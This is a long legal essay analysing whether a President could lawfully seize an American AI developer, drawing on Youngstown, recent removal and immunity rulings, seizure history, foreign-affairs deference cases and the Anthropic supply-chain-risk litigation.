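Its textual basis is a difference in wording. Article I gives Congress all legislative powers "herein granted", which suggests that Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, while Article II gives the President "the executive Power" without that phrase. Hamilton relied on this difference in 1793, when he wrote as Pacificus to defend President George Washington's proclamation of U.S. neutrality in the war between Britain and France. He argued that the Clause conveyed executive power in general, subject to the exceptions the Constitution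 states, and that the items listed later in Article II were only part of that power. James Madison, writing as Helvidius, objected that this reading borrowed from the powers of the British king.

Saikrishna Prakash and Michael Ramsey revived Hamilton's argument in *The Executive Power over Foreign Affairs* (2001). They argued that educated readers in the 1780s, who knew the work of John Locke, Montesquieu and William Blackstone, understood executive power to include the conduct of foreign relations. In their view, the Constitution took some of that power away, for instance by giving Congress the power to declare war, and left the rest to the President.

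*Slaughter* gives this reading some support. The Constitution does not mention a power to fire officials, yet the majority found one in the Vesting Clause and held that Congress cannot restrict it. That is hard to reconcile with Jackson's 1952 opinion, which treated the Clause as "an allocation to the presidential office of the generic powers thereafter stated". Roberts also cited Hamilton's Pacificus essay as evidence that removal is part of the executive power. A government lawyer could fairly argue that the Court has accepted that the President has unlisted powers and now only has to decide which ones.

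Other historians and lawyers think the residual-power reading gets the founding generation wrong. Curtis Bradley and Martin Flaherty, in *Executive Power Essentialism and Foreign Affairs* (2004), found little evidence in the drafting and ratification debates that people understood the Clause as a source of foreign affairs powers. Julian Davis Mortenson, in *Article II Vests the Executive Power, Not the Royal Prerogative* (2019), draws on much more eighteenth-century writing and concludes that "executive power" meant the authority to carry out instructions that someone else had laid down, normally in a law. The king's wider powers, including those over war and diplomacy, had a different name, the royal prerogative. On Mortenson's account, Taft's sentence is close to a complete definition of the Clause, and the President's other powers come from the specific grants that follow it.

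Either view can support the removal power. If the President's job is to execute the laws through deputies, that job implies a power to dismiss deputies who disobey. Taft and Roberts both explained removal this way, as a means of supervising the execution of the laws. A power to take over a company is much harder to derive from that job, because the Secretary would have no law to execute, only the President's own order.

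Even if the Court accepted the residual-power reading, that would not be enough to justify a seizure. Prakash and Ramsey deny that the President's foreign affairs power includes making domestic law or spending money, and they leave Congress the powers the Constitution gave it. Washington's neutrality policy ran into a similar limit. He could announce the position of the United States, but when the government prosecuted an American sailor, Gideon Henfield, for serving on a French privateer, the jury acquitted him. Congress did not pass a criminal neutrality statute until 1794. A President relying on this tradition could decide whether to negotiate with China over AI, but would need a broader theory than Prakash and Ramsey's, the best-known modern defense of residual power, to take an American company's property.

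### Powers that Congress cannot touch

Government lawyers could use one recent decision to turn Jackson's opinion against the company. In July 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. United States*, the Court held 6–3 that a former President has absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within his "conclusive and preclusive" constitutional authority, at least presumptive immunity for his other official acts, and none for unofficial acts. Roberts took that phrase from Jackson's discussion of Presidents who act against the will of Congress. Roberts wrote that when a power belongs to the President alone, Congress cannot act on the subject and courts cannot examine how he uses it.

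*Power and Immunity in Youngstown and Trump v. United States* (2026), an essay in the University of Pennsylvania's law review, compares Roberts's quotations with the full passage and argues that he turned Jackson's warning into an endorsement. Jackson warned courts that a claim to exclusive power "must be scrutinized with caution" because it threatens the balance of the constitutional system. The criticism of Roberts is reasonable, but it would not help the company much before the justices who joined him.

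The company can find better support in the immunity opinion itself. Roberts cited *Youngstown* repeatedly and accepted its rule that presidential power must come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress. He also wrote that courts may rule that a President lacks the authority he claims, and gave Truman's seizure of the steel mills as an example. The essay seems right to conclude that the decision left *Youngstown*'s rule in place.

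Lawyers have nonetheless used the phrase outside criminal law. At the *Slaughter* argument, according to Reason, Solicitor General John Sauer, who represents the government before the Court, called removal power "conclusive and preclusive". Slaughter's lawyer used the same test to explain which agencies Congress could insulate from the President. The essay also reports a warning from the law professor Trevor Morrison that the administration was moving toward a claim that courts cannot review any presidential order about executing the law. In the test case, that would mean treating the order as a private matter between the President and the Secretary of Commerce. The company, however, would be complaining about what the Secretary does to its property, and the steel companies likewise sued Sawyer rather than Truman. Immunity might keep a President out of prison after an unlawful seizure, but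 the seizure would still be unlawful.

A court would probably place the order in Jackson's lowest category, where the President wins only if seizing property is one of these exclusive powers, over which Congress has no say. If the court instead thought Congress had been silent, the government could rely on the weaker claim that the President shares the power with Congress.

The case for exclusive power is weak. In *Slaughter*, Roberts compared removal with the powers to grant pardons, veto bills and recognize foreign governments. These powers let the President spare people punishment, reject legislation, or deal with his own subordinates and foreign states, but none lets him take something from a private citizen. In the immunity case, the Court added decisions about investigation and prosecution. Those can hurt private citizens, but a prosecutor needs a criminal statute and has to persuade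 a judge and jury.

If seizure were exclusively a presidential power, Congress could not regulate it at all. The conditions in the plant-seizure law would be unconstitutional, as would those in the requisition power that Congress let expire in 1953. Congress could not even require the government to make an offer before taking a factory. Yet a wartime takeover of industry also involves Congress's own powers over commerce, the armed forces and spending. Even Truman did not go so far as to claim exclusive power. He reported the steel seizure to Congress, which would have made little sense if Congress had no say.

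*Trump v. United States and the Separation of Powers*, another essay in the same law review, would shrink the exclusive category further, arguing that the Court's own examples of exclusive authority do not belong in it. The current majority is unlikely to agree, since it added removal to the list in June. But adding control over private property would be a different kind of step, because the majority justified removal by the President's need to supervise his own branch.

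### Pressing a company without seizing it

The removal cases do give a President new ways to influence an AI developer through agencies that already have legal power over private business. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) finds that the President can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* (2026), expects the decision to expand the President's power over these agencies' priorities, including whom they pursue.

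An AI developer deals with several of these agencies. The FTC can investigate how the company uses customer data or advertises its models, and can demand documents before the company buys a rival. In September 2025 a court entered a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in an FTC case. The Securities and Exchange Commission decides what a company must disclose when it sells shares to the public. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees the interstate transmission of electricity, which matters to anyone building data centers. Before June, a President who wanted all of these agencies to pressure one company at once had to persuade commissioners he could not easily fire. Gorsuch joined the majority but warned in a separate opinion that a business out of favor with the White House might fend off one agency and then face another.

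This pressure has a different legal basis from a seizure. Each agency still has to point to a statute, follow the required procedures and defend its decision in court. Full presidential control of the FTC, for example, gives the agency no new power to run a company's data centers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could also take back agencies' powers or require a minimum number of commissioners to be present before an agency acts. Taking back the powers would be difficult because a President would probably veto the bill.

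The new control also matters less to the test case, because the President could always fire the Secretary of Commerce. If the Secretary thought the order unlawful and refused to sign the papers, the President could find someone who would, as he could have before *Slaughter*. The decision mostly gives the President a way to avoid giving such an order. A developer facing three investigations and a delayed share sale may well agree to his terms, leaving no seizure for a court to review. The company could challenge each action separately, perhaps arguing that the stated reasons were a pretext, but this would be slower and less certain than asking a judge to order the return of a building that the government has openly taken.

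## Would past presidential seizures count in the government's favor?

Truman's lawyers argued that "historical precedent" supported the steel seizure because earlier Presidents had also taken over private businesses. Lawyers defending the AI order would make the same argument, which relies on historical gloss, the use of long, accepted government practice as evidence of what the Constitution allows. Black gave such arguments little attention, but Frankfurter took them more seriously, and lawyers still start from his test.

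### Frankfurter counts the seizures

In his separate opinion in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer*, Justice Frankfurter wrote that traditional ways of governing "cannot supplant the Constitution or legislation" but can give meaning to the Constitution's words. He wrote that a presidential practice could count as a gloss on "executive Power" if it was "systematic, unbroken" and "long pursued to the knowledge of the Congress", and if nobody had questioned it before.

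Frankfurter's example of a practice that met his test came from *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915). Congress had opened public land to private claims, and the President closed some of it to protect the oil. The Court upheld the order. Presidents had temporarily withdrawn public land 252 times over 80 years to give Congress time to decide what to do with it, and Congress had let them. He also pointed out that this land belonged to the United States, which is not true of an AI company's model weights.

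He then looked for seizures of private businesses that a President had carried out without a statute while the country was not at war.

| Seizures | Number | Why they did not help Truman |
|---|---|---|
| Lincoln's, of railroads during the Civil War | Not counted | Fighting had already interrupted troop movements to Washington, and Congress ratified the order |
| Wilson's, around the First World War | 11 | Wilson acted, or claimed to act, under statutes |
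| Roosevelt's, under existing law | 3 | Congress had authorized them |
| Roosevelt's, after Congress declared war in December 1941 | 6 | Truman's lawyers disclaimed the powers of a declared war |
| Roosevelt's, from June to December 1941 | 3 | Too few, over too short a time |

The Roosevelt figures stop at June 1943, when Congress gave him an express power to seize plants.

The three seizures of 1941 are the closest precedents for the AI order. The United States was not yet at war, and Roosevelt had declared a national emergency over a threat from abroad. After labor disputes, he sent the Army or Navy to take over an aircraft factory in California, a shipyard in New Jersey and a New Jersey maker of aircraft parts. Frankfurter concluded that three isolated cases did not amount, in "number, scope, duration or contemporaneous legal justification", to a practice like the one in *Midwest Oil*,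 but he did not rule on whether the seizures were lawful.

As attorney general, Robert Jackson had defended the takeover of the aircraft factory. In 1952 he denied that the takeover was a precedent for the steel order and said his earlier advocacy would not bind him as a judge.

Congress had a much longer record of providing for seizures. In FindLaw's text, Frankfurter counted at least 16 times since 1916 that it had done so, each time with limits and safeguards. This history supports the AI company because the regular practice was for Congress to authorize seizures and for Presidents to carry them out.

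Frankfurter left open whether a president could seize property for a short, stated period if the seizure ended automatically unless Congress approved it. The government might therefore limit the AI order to 60 days, to make it look more like the land withdrawals, which kept things as they were until Congress could act. But the government could keep a copy of an AI company's model after returning it, whereas a steel company that got its mill back after 60 days would be roughly where it started.

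### When Congress goes along

The government's best example of historical gloss working against an American company is *Dames & Moore*. In January 1981, in return for the release of 52 hostages, the United States agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. President Ronald Reagan suspended the lawsuits by executive order. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, sued the U.S. government. It had a claim of about $3.5 million for work on a nuclear project in Iran.

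Justice William Rehnquist found no statute that specifically authorized the suspension, but the Court upheld it. Presidents had been settling citizens' claims against foreign governments since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952, and Congress had passed a law in 1949 to help distribute the proceeds. Rehnquist quoted Frankfurter's test but applied it less strictly, asking mainly whether Congress had acquiesced. He wrote that past practice does not create power by itself but does raise a presumption that Congress has consented.

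The AI order would get no comparable presumption. Congress made claims settlements easier, but it has put conditions on seizures and let the broadest seizure power expire. The company Dames & Moore also kept its claim, though it had to take it to the tribunal instead of an American court. Roberts limited *Dames & Moore* to claims settlement in his opinion in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), and the current Court has shown little interest in extending it.

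The Court's fullest modern debate about gloss came in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). President Barack Obama had used his power to fill vacancies during Senate recesses to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board during a three-day break. All nine justices found the appointments invalid, but they split 5–4 on the reasoning. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion, which Sotomayor and Kagan joined, read the recess power broadly because Presidents had used it broadly for generations, even though some of that practice began long after the founding. The majority still held that three days was too short.

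Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Roberts, Thomas and Alito, agreed only with the result. He accused the majority of adopting an "adverse-possession theory" of executive power, in which a President can gain power through long use, much as someone who openly occupies another person's land for long enough can become its owner. He argued that a President can take a position alone and defend it for decades, while Congress finds it much harder to organize a response. He would let practice settle the meaning of an unclear clause only if the practice had been "open, widespread, and unchallenged since the early days of the Republic".

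### Would the same rule apply to Presidents?

In *Slaughter*, Roberts used Scalia's comparison again, this time against Congress. Slaughter had argued that Congress relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for decades when it designed independent agencies. The Supreme Court answered that no branch may "rely on adverse possession to claim power that the Constitution vests elsewhere", and cited Scalia's opinion.

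Sotomayor's dissent traced agencies of this kind back to the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887 and argued that such a long practice deserved significant weight. Roberts replied that the Court had never endorsed a "practice-makes-perfect theory of congressional power". He cited *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which struck down the legislative veto, which let one chamber of Congress cancel an executive decision. Congress and Presidents had enacted nearly 300 of these vetoes over 50 years, and the Court said their popularity was a reason to review them more closely.

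The adverse possession line refers to every branch, and Scalia first used it against a President. Applied evenly, the rule means that Roosevelt's three seizures in 1941 could not have given his successors a seizure power. But the line covers only power that the Constitution "vests elsewhere", and it doesn't settle whether Article II gives this power to the President, as the government would argue.

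The majority also might not apply its rule evenly. In the same opinion, Roberts relied heavily on practice that favored the President. He quoted James Madison's idea that a regular course of practice can "liquidate," or settle, the meaning of an unclear provision, and said this had happened to the removal power after 1789. A skeptic could reasonably say that he gave great weight to early practice that helped the President and none to 140 years of later practice that helped Congress.

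Roberts's use of history is easier to defend because Congress was the branch giving up power, and a branch's concessions are better evidence than its claims on its own behalf. The First Congress conceded that the President could remove officials. Senator Daniel Webster, a fierce opponent of Andrew Jackson, called that power "a settled point" even as Jackson was firing hundreds of officials.

Presidents conceded ground to Congress on seizures. Wilson relied on statutes for his seizures. Roosevelt vetoed the 1943 seizure law, but after Congress overrode him, his attorney general relied on it to justify seizing the retailer Montgomery Ward. After losing the steel case, Truman asked Congress for authority to seize the mills, but Congress refused, and the strike went on for 53 days. If the majority gives weight to the kind of history it credited in *Slaughter*, this record should help the company.

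### How old must a practice be?

In *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), which upheld a ban on gun possession by people under domestic-violence restraining orders, the justices argued at length about the use of history from after ratification. Barrett wrote that the history surrounding ratification is generally decisive, and that relying on later tradition requires a separate justification. Kavanaugh was more open to later practice, which he thought can show what vague constitutional text means if it is reasonably consistent and longstanding.

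Thomas had taken a stricter view in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), writing that later practice cannot override the original meaning of the text. Gorsuch seems close to that view. In *Slaughter* he wrote that the Court had "tolerated adventurous theories long enough", although some of those theories had shaped the government for a century. In their *Slaughter* dissent, Sotomayor, Kagan and Jackson gave real weight to practice that began after the founding, especially when Congress and Presidents had built it together.

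These positions are less fixed than they look. In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024), a dispute over how Congress may fund an agency, Kavanaugh and Barrett both joined an opinion in which Kagan stressed that Congress had used flexible funding from the founding to the present. Roberts joined Scalia's opinion in 2014, but he gave great weight to two centuries of negotiation between Presidents and Congress in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), a case about congressional subpoenas for the President's financial records. Nearly all of these justices can find a practice persuasive if it began early and continued without a break.

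Presidential seizure is not such a practice. A justice looking for early history would find *Little v. Barreme* (1804), which arose from an undeclared naval war with France. Congress had authorized the Navy to stop American ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's administration told captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well, and Captain George Little captured one. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the President's instructions could not make the capture lawful, even though the threat was foreign, because Congress had authorized only narrower seizures. Little had to pay damages. Marshall left open what the President might have done if Congress had not legislated, so the case helps the company most if the seizure statutes already cover the subject fully.

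Kavanaugh's approach would allow a court to consider the 1941 seizures, but three takeovers in six months are not a consistent or longstanding practice. The dissenters' approach would include the laws Frankfurter counted, because Congress and Presidents made them together. Every approach seems to favor the company, so the justices' disagreement over method matters less here than usual.

The government could try to strengthen its position by describing the practice more generally. Presidents have often acted first in a crisis and asked Congress for approval later, as Lincoln did. Described that way, the history is long and includes some admired Presidents, but almost any emergency action would fit the description. Frankfurter compared seizures of industrial property with other seizures of industrial property, and a court that followed him would not count Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus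 as support for taking over a data center.

### The record since 1952

*Youngstown* itself is the largest break in the history the government would rely on. Frankfurter required a practice that was unbroken and unquestioned. In 1952 the companies challenged the President's claim, the Court rejected it, and Congress chose not to support it. Even if the earlier seizures had begun to establish a practice, it ended that year.

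No President since Truman appears to have taken over a major American company on constitutional authority alone. When the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008, it used a law that Congress had passed that July. Nuclear technology is perhaps a closer comparison with AI. After the Second World War, the United States wanted to keep its lead in a technology of enormous military importance, and Congress put nuclear materials under public ownership through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

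In *Slaughter*, Roberts repeated Taft's observation that for 74 years after 1789, no statute, executive act or Supreme Court decision had contradicted the First Congress's view of removal. *Youngstown* is now also 74 years old. A justice who counts only early practice would give the years since *Youngstown* little independent weight, but those years make it hard to argue that the country has quietly accepted presidential seizures.

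### Force abroad and property at home

The executive branch uses gloss most confidently to defend military action. In *April 2018 Airstrikes Against Syrian Chemical-Weapons Facilities* (2018), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel defended the strikes partly by citing a "deeply rooted historical practice" of limited military action without Congress. The office asks whether an operation serves the national interest and whether its expected nature, scope and duration fall short of a war that only Congress can declare.

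The government used the same approach to justify the operation of January 3, 2026, in which American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Two days later, a law professor predicted such gloss-based arguments in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026). The government then released a redacted memo that Assistant Attorney General Elliot Gaiser had drafted in December. Gaiser relied on the office's historical framework, according to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026). Lawfare reports that the administration again cited the President's constitutional powers as Commander in Chief and Chief Executive for the 2026 campaign against Iran.

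Just Security's critical analysis, *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, shows how this kind of precedent can grow. In 1994 the office approved sending troops to Haiti, noting that no bombardment would precede them. In 2011 it approved bombing Libya, noting that no ground invasion would follow. The Venezuela operation combined bombing with ground troops, and Gaiser drew on both opinions. According to the analysis, the courts and Congress have never ratified the office's test, but they haven't challenged it aggressively either.

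This history is weak support for seizing property at home, because the office's test addresses when military force becomes a war that Congress must declare. A President could meet that test and still be unable to identify a law that allows the Secretary of Commerce to run a company.

Presidents have also built up the foreign practice with almost no interference from judges. Executive Functions' *On the Legality of the Venezuela Invasion* argues that courts will not review a President's decision to use force abroad, so the executive branch's own precedents and opinions are the only legal framework that matters in practice. Silence from people who had no way to object is poor evidence that they agreed. An AI company could sue on the day of the seizure, as the steel companies did, and a judge would not have to accept the government's account of its own past.

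Even on the use of force abroad, Congress has often objected to Presidents' claims, sometimes in resolutions with support from both parties, according to Just Security's *Congress, the President, and the Use of Military Force in Venezuela*. None of the resolutions became law, because Presidents vetoed them or they fell short of the necessary votes. Frankfurter's test depends on whether anyone had questioned the practice, so failed objections still count against it. A court looking only for acquiescence might give them less weight.

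The Office of Legal Counsel would probably write an opinion defending the AI order before the President signed it. That opinion would provide the contemporaneous legal justification that Frankfurter found lacking in Roosevelt's three seizures of 1941. But the office's lawyers would still have little to cite beyond those three seizures and the one Truman lost in court as examples of Presidents taking over American businesses without a statute or a declared war.

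## How far would national security and rivalry with China move the Court?

With so little history to cite, government lawyers would focus mostly on the danger from China. They would file sworn statements from defense and intelligence officials, some of them classified, and remind the justices that judges know little about frontier AI or Chinese laboratories. Judges usually take such statements seriously. But the statements bear only on whether to believe the President's account of the danger, and the Court would also have to decide whether he has the power to take the company.

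The same is mostly true of national security deference, the weight courts give to the executive's judgment about threats and foreign affairs. A defense secretary knows far more than a judge about what a Chinese model could do in a war, but has no such advantage in reading Article II. The government lost the steel case in 1952 even though it had argued persuasively that the danger was real. Defense Secretary Robert Lovett swore that a steel shortage would put American troops at greater risk, and Vinson pointed out in dissent that the companies had given no reason to doubt the peril. Douglas agreed that the emergency was serious, but he wrote that it "did not create power" and voted against Truman.

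The government would try to merge the factual question with the legal one. Under Clark's approach in 1952, a President's power grows with the emergency unless Congress has prescribed a method, so a court that deferred to the President about the facts would also defer to him about the law. Jackson's uncertain middle category has the same weakness, because the outcome there depends more on events than on theory. The government's best route is therefore to persuade the justices first that Congress has been silent and that the power depends on the facts, and then to ask them to trust the President about the facts.

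### The Jerusalem passport

The Court's most important recent decision on exclusive power in foreign affairs was about the birthplace listed in a child's passport. Menachem Zivotofsky was born in Jerusalem in 2002 to American parents, and his mother asked the embassy in Tel Aviv to record his birthplace as "Jerusalem, Israel". The embassy would write only "Jerusalem". No President had yet acknowledged any country's sovereignty over the city, and the State Department's passports followed that policy. Congress had just passed a law requiring the department to write "Israel" if a citizen born there asked for it. President George W. Bush signed the law but objected that, if mandatory, it interfered with his authority to speak for the United States abroad. Menachem's parents sued to enforce the law.

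A trial judge dismissed the suit as a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to Congress and the President. The Supreme Court disagreed in 2012. It reasoned that judges had to decide only what the law meant and whether it was constitutional, not who rules Jerusalem. This reasoning would help an AI company at the start of its case, since a court can likewise decide who may order a seizure without deciding who is ahead in AI.

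When the case came back, in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the passport law, 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion put the dispute in Jackson's lowest category, so the President could win only if he alone had the power to recognize foreign governments. Kennedy found that he did. The Constitution has the President receive ambassadors, which founding-era writers on international law treated as recognizing the governments that sent them. The President also negotiates treaties and nominates ambassadors, while Congress cannot open relations with a foreign state on its own. Other countries need one clear answer about whether the United States recognizes them. Presidents had given that answer since George Washington received the minister of revolutionary France, and Congress had mostly accepted it. Because the clauses on ambassadors and treaties were enough,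 Kennedy saw no need to consider whether the Vesting Clause added anything.

Secretary of State John Kerry's lawyers had asked for much more, claiming "the bulk of foreign-affairs powers" for the President. They quoted *Curtiss-Wright*, the 1936 arms-embargo case in which the Court called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations. Kennedy replied that the Court "declines to acknowledge that unbounded power".

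Government lawyers have quoted *Curtiss-Wright* for 90 years, usually to support broader claims than the Court decided. The congressional resolution behind Roosevelt's embargo on arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay made violations a crime, and prosecutors charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had given the President too much discretion, but the Court ruled that Congress may give a President wide discretion in foreign affairs. Justice George Sutherland also discussed the President's own powers, though the case did not require it. He called the President the "sole organ" of the federal government in international relations, taking the phrase from a speech John Marshall gave in the House of Representatives in 1800 to defend President John Adams for handing a sailor over to Britain under a treaty.

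Kennedy read the phrase as a description of the President's role in communicating with other governments. He wrote that Congress makes the law in foreign affairs, as it does at home. He cited *Youngstown* and *Little v. Barreme* for the point that a President acting abroad remains subject to the "ordinary controls and checks of Congress".

The law professor Jean Galbraith doubts that this rebuke did much damage. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry and the Balance of Power*, she argues that the opinion as a whole suggests the old language still has influence. The Congressional Research Service's *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) also warned that the reasoning could give the executive an advantage in later disputes. Both concerns have some basis, because Kennedy relied partly on the President's capacity for unity, secrecy and speed, which a President would also claim in an AI race. Of the five justices in Kennedy's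 majority, only Sotomayor and Kagan are still on the Court. Roberts and Alito dissented because they thought the President should have lost.

### From recognition to a data center

Taking over an American company has little in common with recognizing a foreign government. No clause of Article II mentions anything like a takeover. Congress can authorize takeovers by law, and has done so in the plant-seizure law and several others. Foreign governments don't need a single American answer about who manages OpenAI. Presidents have recognized foreign governments since the 1790s, but they have taken over domestic businesses without a statute only a handful of times.

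A careful government lawyer would try to connect control of the company to diplomacy. If the President wanted to negotiate limits on advanced AI with Beijing, he could not credibly promise that American developers would hold back, or threaten that they would speed up, if their executives were free to ignore him. Control of the company would then be part of his bargaining position, and the Court has said that the President alone negotiates with foreign governments.

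But agreements on trade, fishing or pollution also depend on what private companies do, and Presidents ask Congress for the laws they need to keep such promises. In *Medellín*, President Bush had sent a memorandum to make Texas courts obey an international court's ruling. The United States had a treaty obligation to comply, and the Court accepted that the President's reasons were compelling, but it held that he could not turn the obligation into domestic law by himself. A President still seeking an agreement would have a weaker claim than Bush did.

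### Motive and the travel ban

To argue for deference, the government would rely on *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). In September 2017, after courts had blocked much of two earlier orders, Trump restricted entry by nationals of eight countries, six of them with Muslim majorities. The challengers argued that he had exceeded his powers under immigration law and had acted out of hostility to Muslims. The Court ruled for him, 5–4, and four of the five justices in the majority are still on the Court.

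Roberts, writing for the majority, found the President's power in a statute that lets him suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whenever he finds that their entry "would be detrimental to the interests of the United States". Roberts wrote that the provision "exudes deference to the President in every clause". It required only a finding, and Trump had made one after several agencies reviewed how well other countries shared information about their travelers. Roberts was willing to assume that the President could not use the provision to override other parts of immigration law, but he saw no conflict between those parts and Trump's restrictions.

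So Congress had told the courts to trust the President, and they did. In the test case nobody has told them to.

The decision's approach to motive could hurt the company more. As a candidate, Trump had called for "a total and complete shutdown of Muslims entering the United States". The majority considered his statements but asked only whether the policy had a plausible connection to national security apart from religious hostility. It found one in the agencies' review, the removal of some Muslim-majority countries from the list, and the waivers and exceptions. The government rarely loses under such a lenient test. If the Court applied it to the AI order, a company that had criticized the President would struggle to prove that he wanted to punish it rather than beat China.

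The test probably would not carry over in full. Roberts justified it on the grounds that courts have long left decisions about admitting foreigners mostly to Congress and the President, and that foreigners abroad have no constitutional right to enter. An American company has constitutional protection for its property and its speech. In the same opinion, Roberts rejected *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), in which the Court had accepted a claim of military necessity for excluding Japanese Americans from the West Coast. He wrote that sending citizens to camps on the basis of race was "outside the scope of Presidential authority". Those camps are only remotely comparable to the seizure of a data center, but Roberts treated the extent of a President's authority as a question for judges, even where the government had claimed a wartime emergency.

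Roberts was less trusting the following year. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he wanted to add a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record suggested that he had decided to add the question before looking for a reason. Roberts and four liberal justices rejected his explanation as contrived. Just Security describes an unresolved tension between that case and *Hawaii*. It cites recent rulings against the President's orders punishing law firms and against the revocation of the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. In each, judges concluded that the government had used national security as a pretext.

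The government would answer that a census question has nothing to do with foreign threats. That difference is real, and it makes the outcome of a dispute over motive hard to predict. The company would do better to argue first that the President lacks the power to seize it, because without that power he loses even if his motive is sincere.

### TikTok with and without Congress

TikTok allows an unusually direct comparison because Trump acted against the company on his own before Congress did. In August 2020 he cited the threat from China and used IEEPA to prohibit dealings with the app, whose parent company, ByteDance, is based in Beijing. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions. IEEPA does not let a President restrict personal communications or the exchange of informational materials, and the judges thought he had probably done both. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington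 ruled against the government even though he accepted that China posed a significant threat to national security.

In April 2024, Congress passed its own law barring app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law without a dissent in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The justices accepted that China might use data from the app's about 170 million American users for espionage. The company objected that China had better ways to spy, but the Court thought the government could make its own prediction, even without proof that China had used the data this way.

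Government lawyers would rightly cite *TikTok*, in which the Court accepted a forecast about China, because the AI order also rests on a forecast. But there the justices accepted the joint judgment of Congress and the President about a company controlled by a foreign adversary. An American developer with American managers is not under such control, even if a foreign investor holds a minority stake.

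Even with a statute, the government did not take TikTok. ByteDance could choose a buyer, subject to the President's approval, or lose the American market. Trump then put off enforcing the law for about a year while his administration arranged a sale. The delay made the danger look less pressing than the Biden administration's lawyers had told the Court it was.

### The National Guard in Chicago

The current Court came closest to ruling on inherent presidential power at home in *Trump v. Illinois*, an interim order of December 23, 2025. On October 4 the President had called 300 members of the Illinois National Guard into federal service, and Texas Guard members followed the next day. He wanted them to protect federal officers and property around Chicago from what the government described as attacks that impeded immigration enforcement. He relied on a law that lets a President call up the Guard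 when he cannot enforce federal law with the "regular forces". A trial judge blocked the move, and the appeals court did not let the troops deploy while the case continued.

According to SCOTUSblog, Solicitor General Sauer first argued that courts have no role in deciding whether the conditions for a National Guard deployment exist. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* reports that he also accused the lower courts of "judicially micromanaging" the President's powers as commander in chief. This was about as strong an argument for deference as he could make, but the Court did not grant the order he wanted. The justices interpreted the Guard law and left open whether judges may review a President's findings under it.

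In *Trump v. Illinois*, the Court read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military. Goldsmith (2025) explains in *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois* that, under this reading, a President must show that he is unable to execute the laws with the Army and the other regular forces before calling up the Guard. That requirement makes sense only where he could lawfully use those forces. The Posse Comitatus Act prohibits the military from executing the laws unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it, and the President had cited no statutory exception.

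The President instead claimed an inherent authority to protect federal personnel and property. The Court did not decide whether he has it. Executive branch lawyers have long maintained that guarding federal buildings does not violate the Posse Comitatus Act because it does not count as executing the laws. The Court reasoned that, if they are right, it is hard to see how guarding buildings could be the execution of the laws that the Guard statute requires.

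Some coverage made the order sound broader than it was. PoliticusUSA reported that the Court had rejected the President's use of inherent constitutional authority. Richardson (2025), in *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois*, quoted the key sentence without its reference to the specific statute. California Insider's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump's Deployment of National Guard to Chicago* quotes the sentence more fully, showing that it concerns whether the Guard law permits the President to call up troops in the exercise of inherent authority. Alito, one of three dissenters, complained that the majority had not explained why that authority was insufficient, which suggests that the majority had not ruled on the point.

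The order therefore gives an AI company modest support. It helps most because the justices still expected the President's lawyers to name a source of authority and show that it covered what he had done, even though he had invoked danger and military command. In the test case, the lawyers would name Article II. But the inherent power at issue in Chicago was the power to protect the government's own employees and buildings, which is far narrower than a power to take someone else's property.

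### Two rulings on Anthropic

The closest litigation about AI began after the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, blacklisted Anthropic by designating it a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and got opposite results within a month.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She acknowledged that the government deserves deference on weighty questions of national security. But its whole explanation came from one four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. In March an official had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military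 operation. The government later backed away from that claim, and neither side disputed that Anthropic had no access to models running on the Pentagon's systems.

Lin also compared the claimed danger with how officials had behaved. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Three days before the blacklisting, Hegseth had threatened to use the DPA, treating the company's services as essential to national security. The day after the designation became final, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Citing the census case, Lin found the stated reasons implausible and apparently pretextual. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism.

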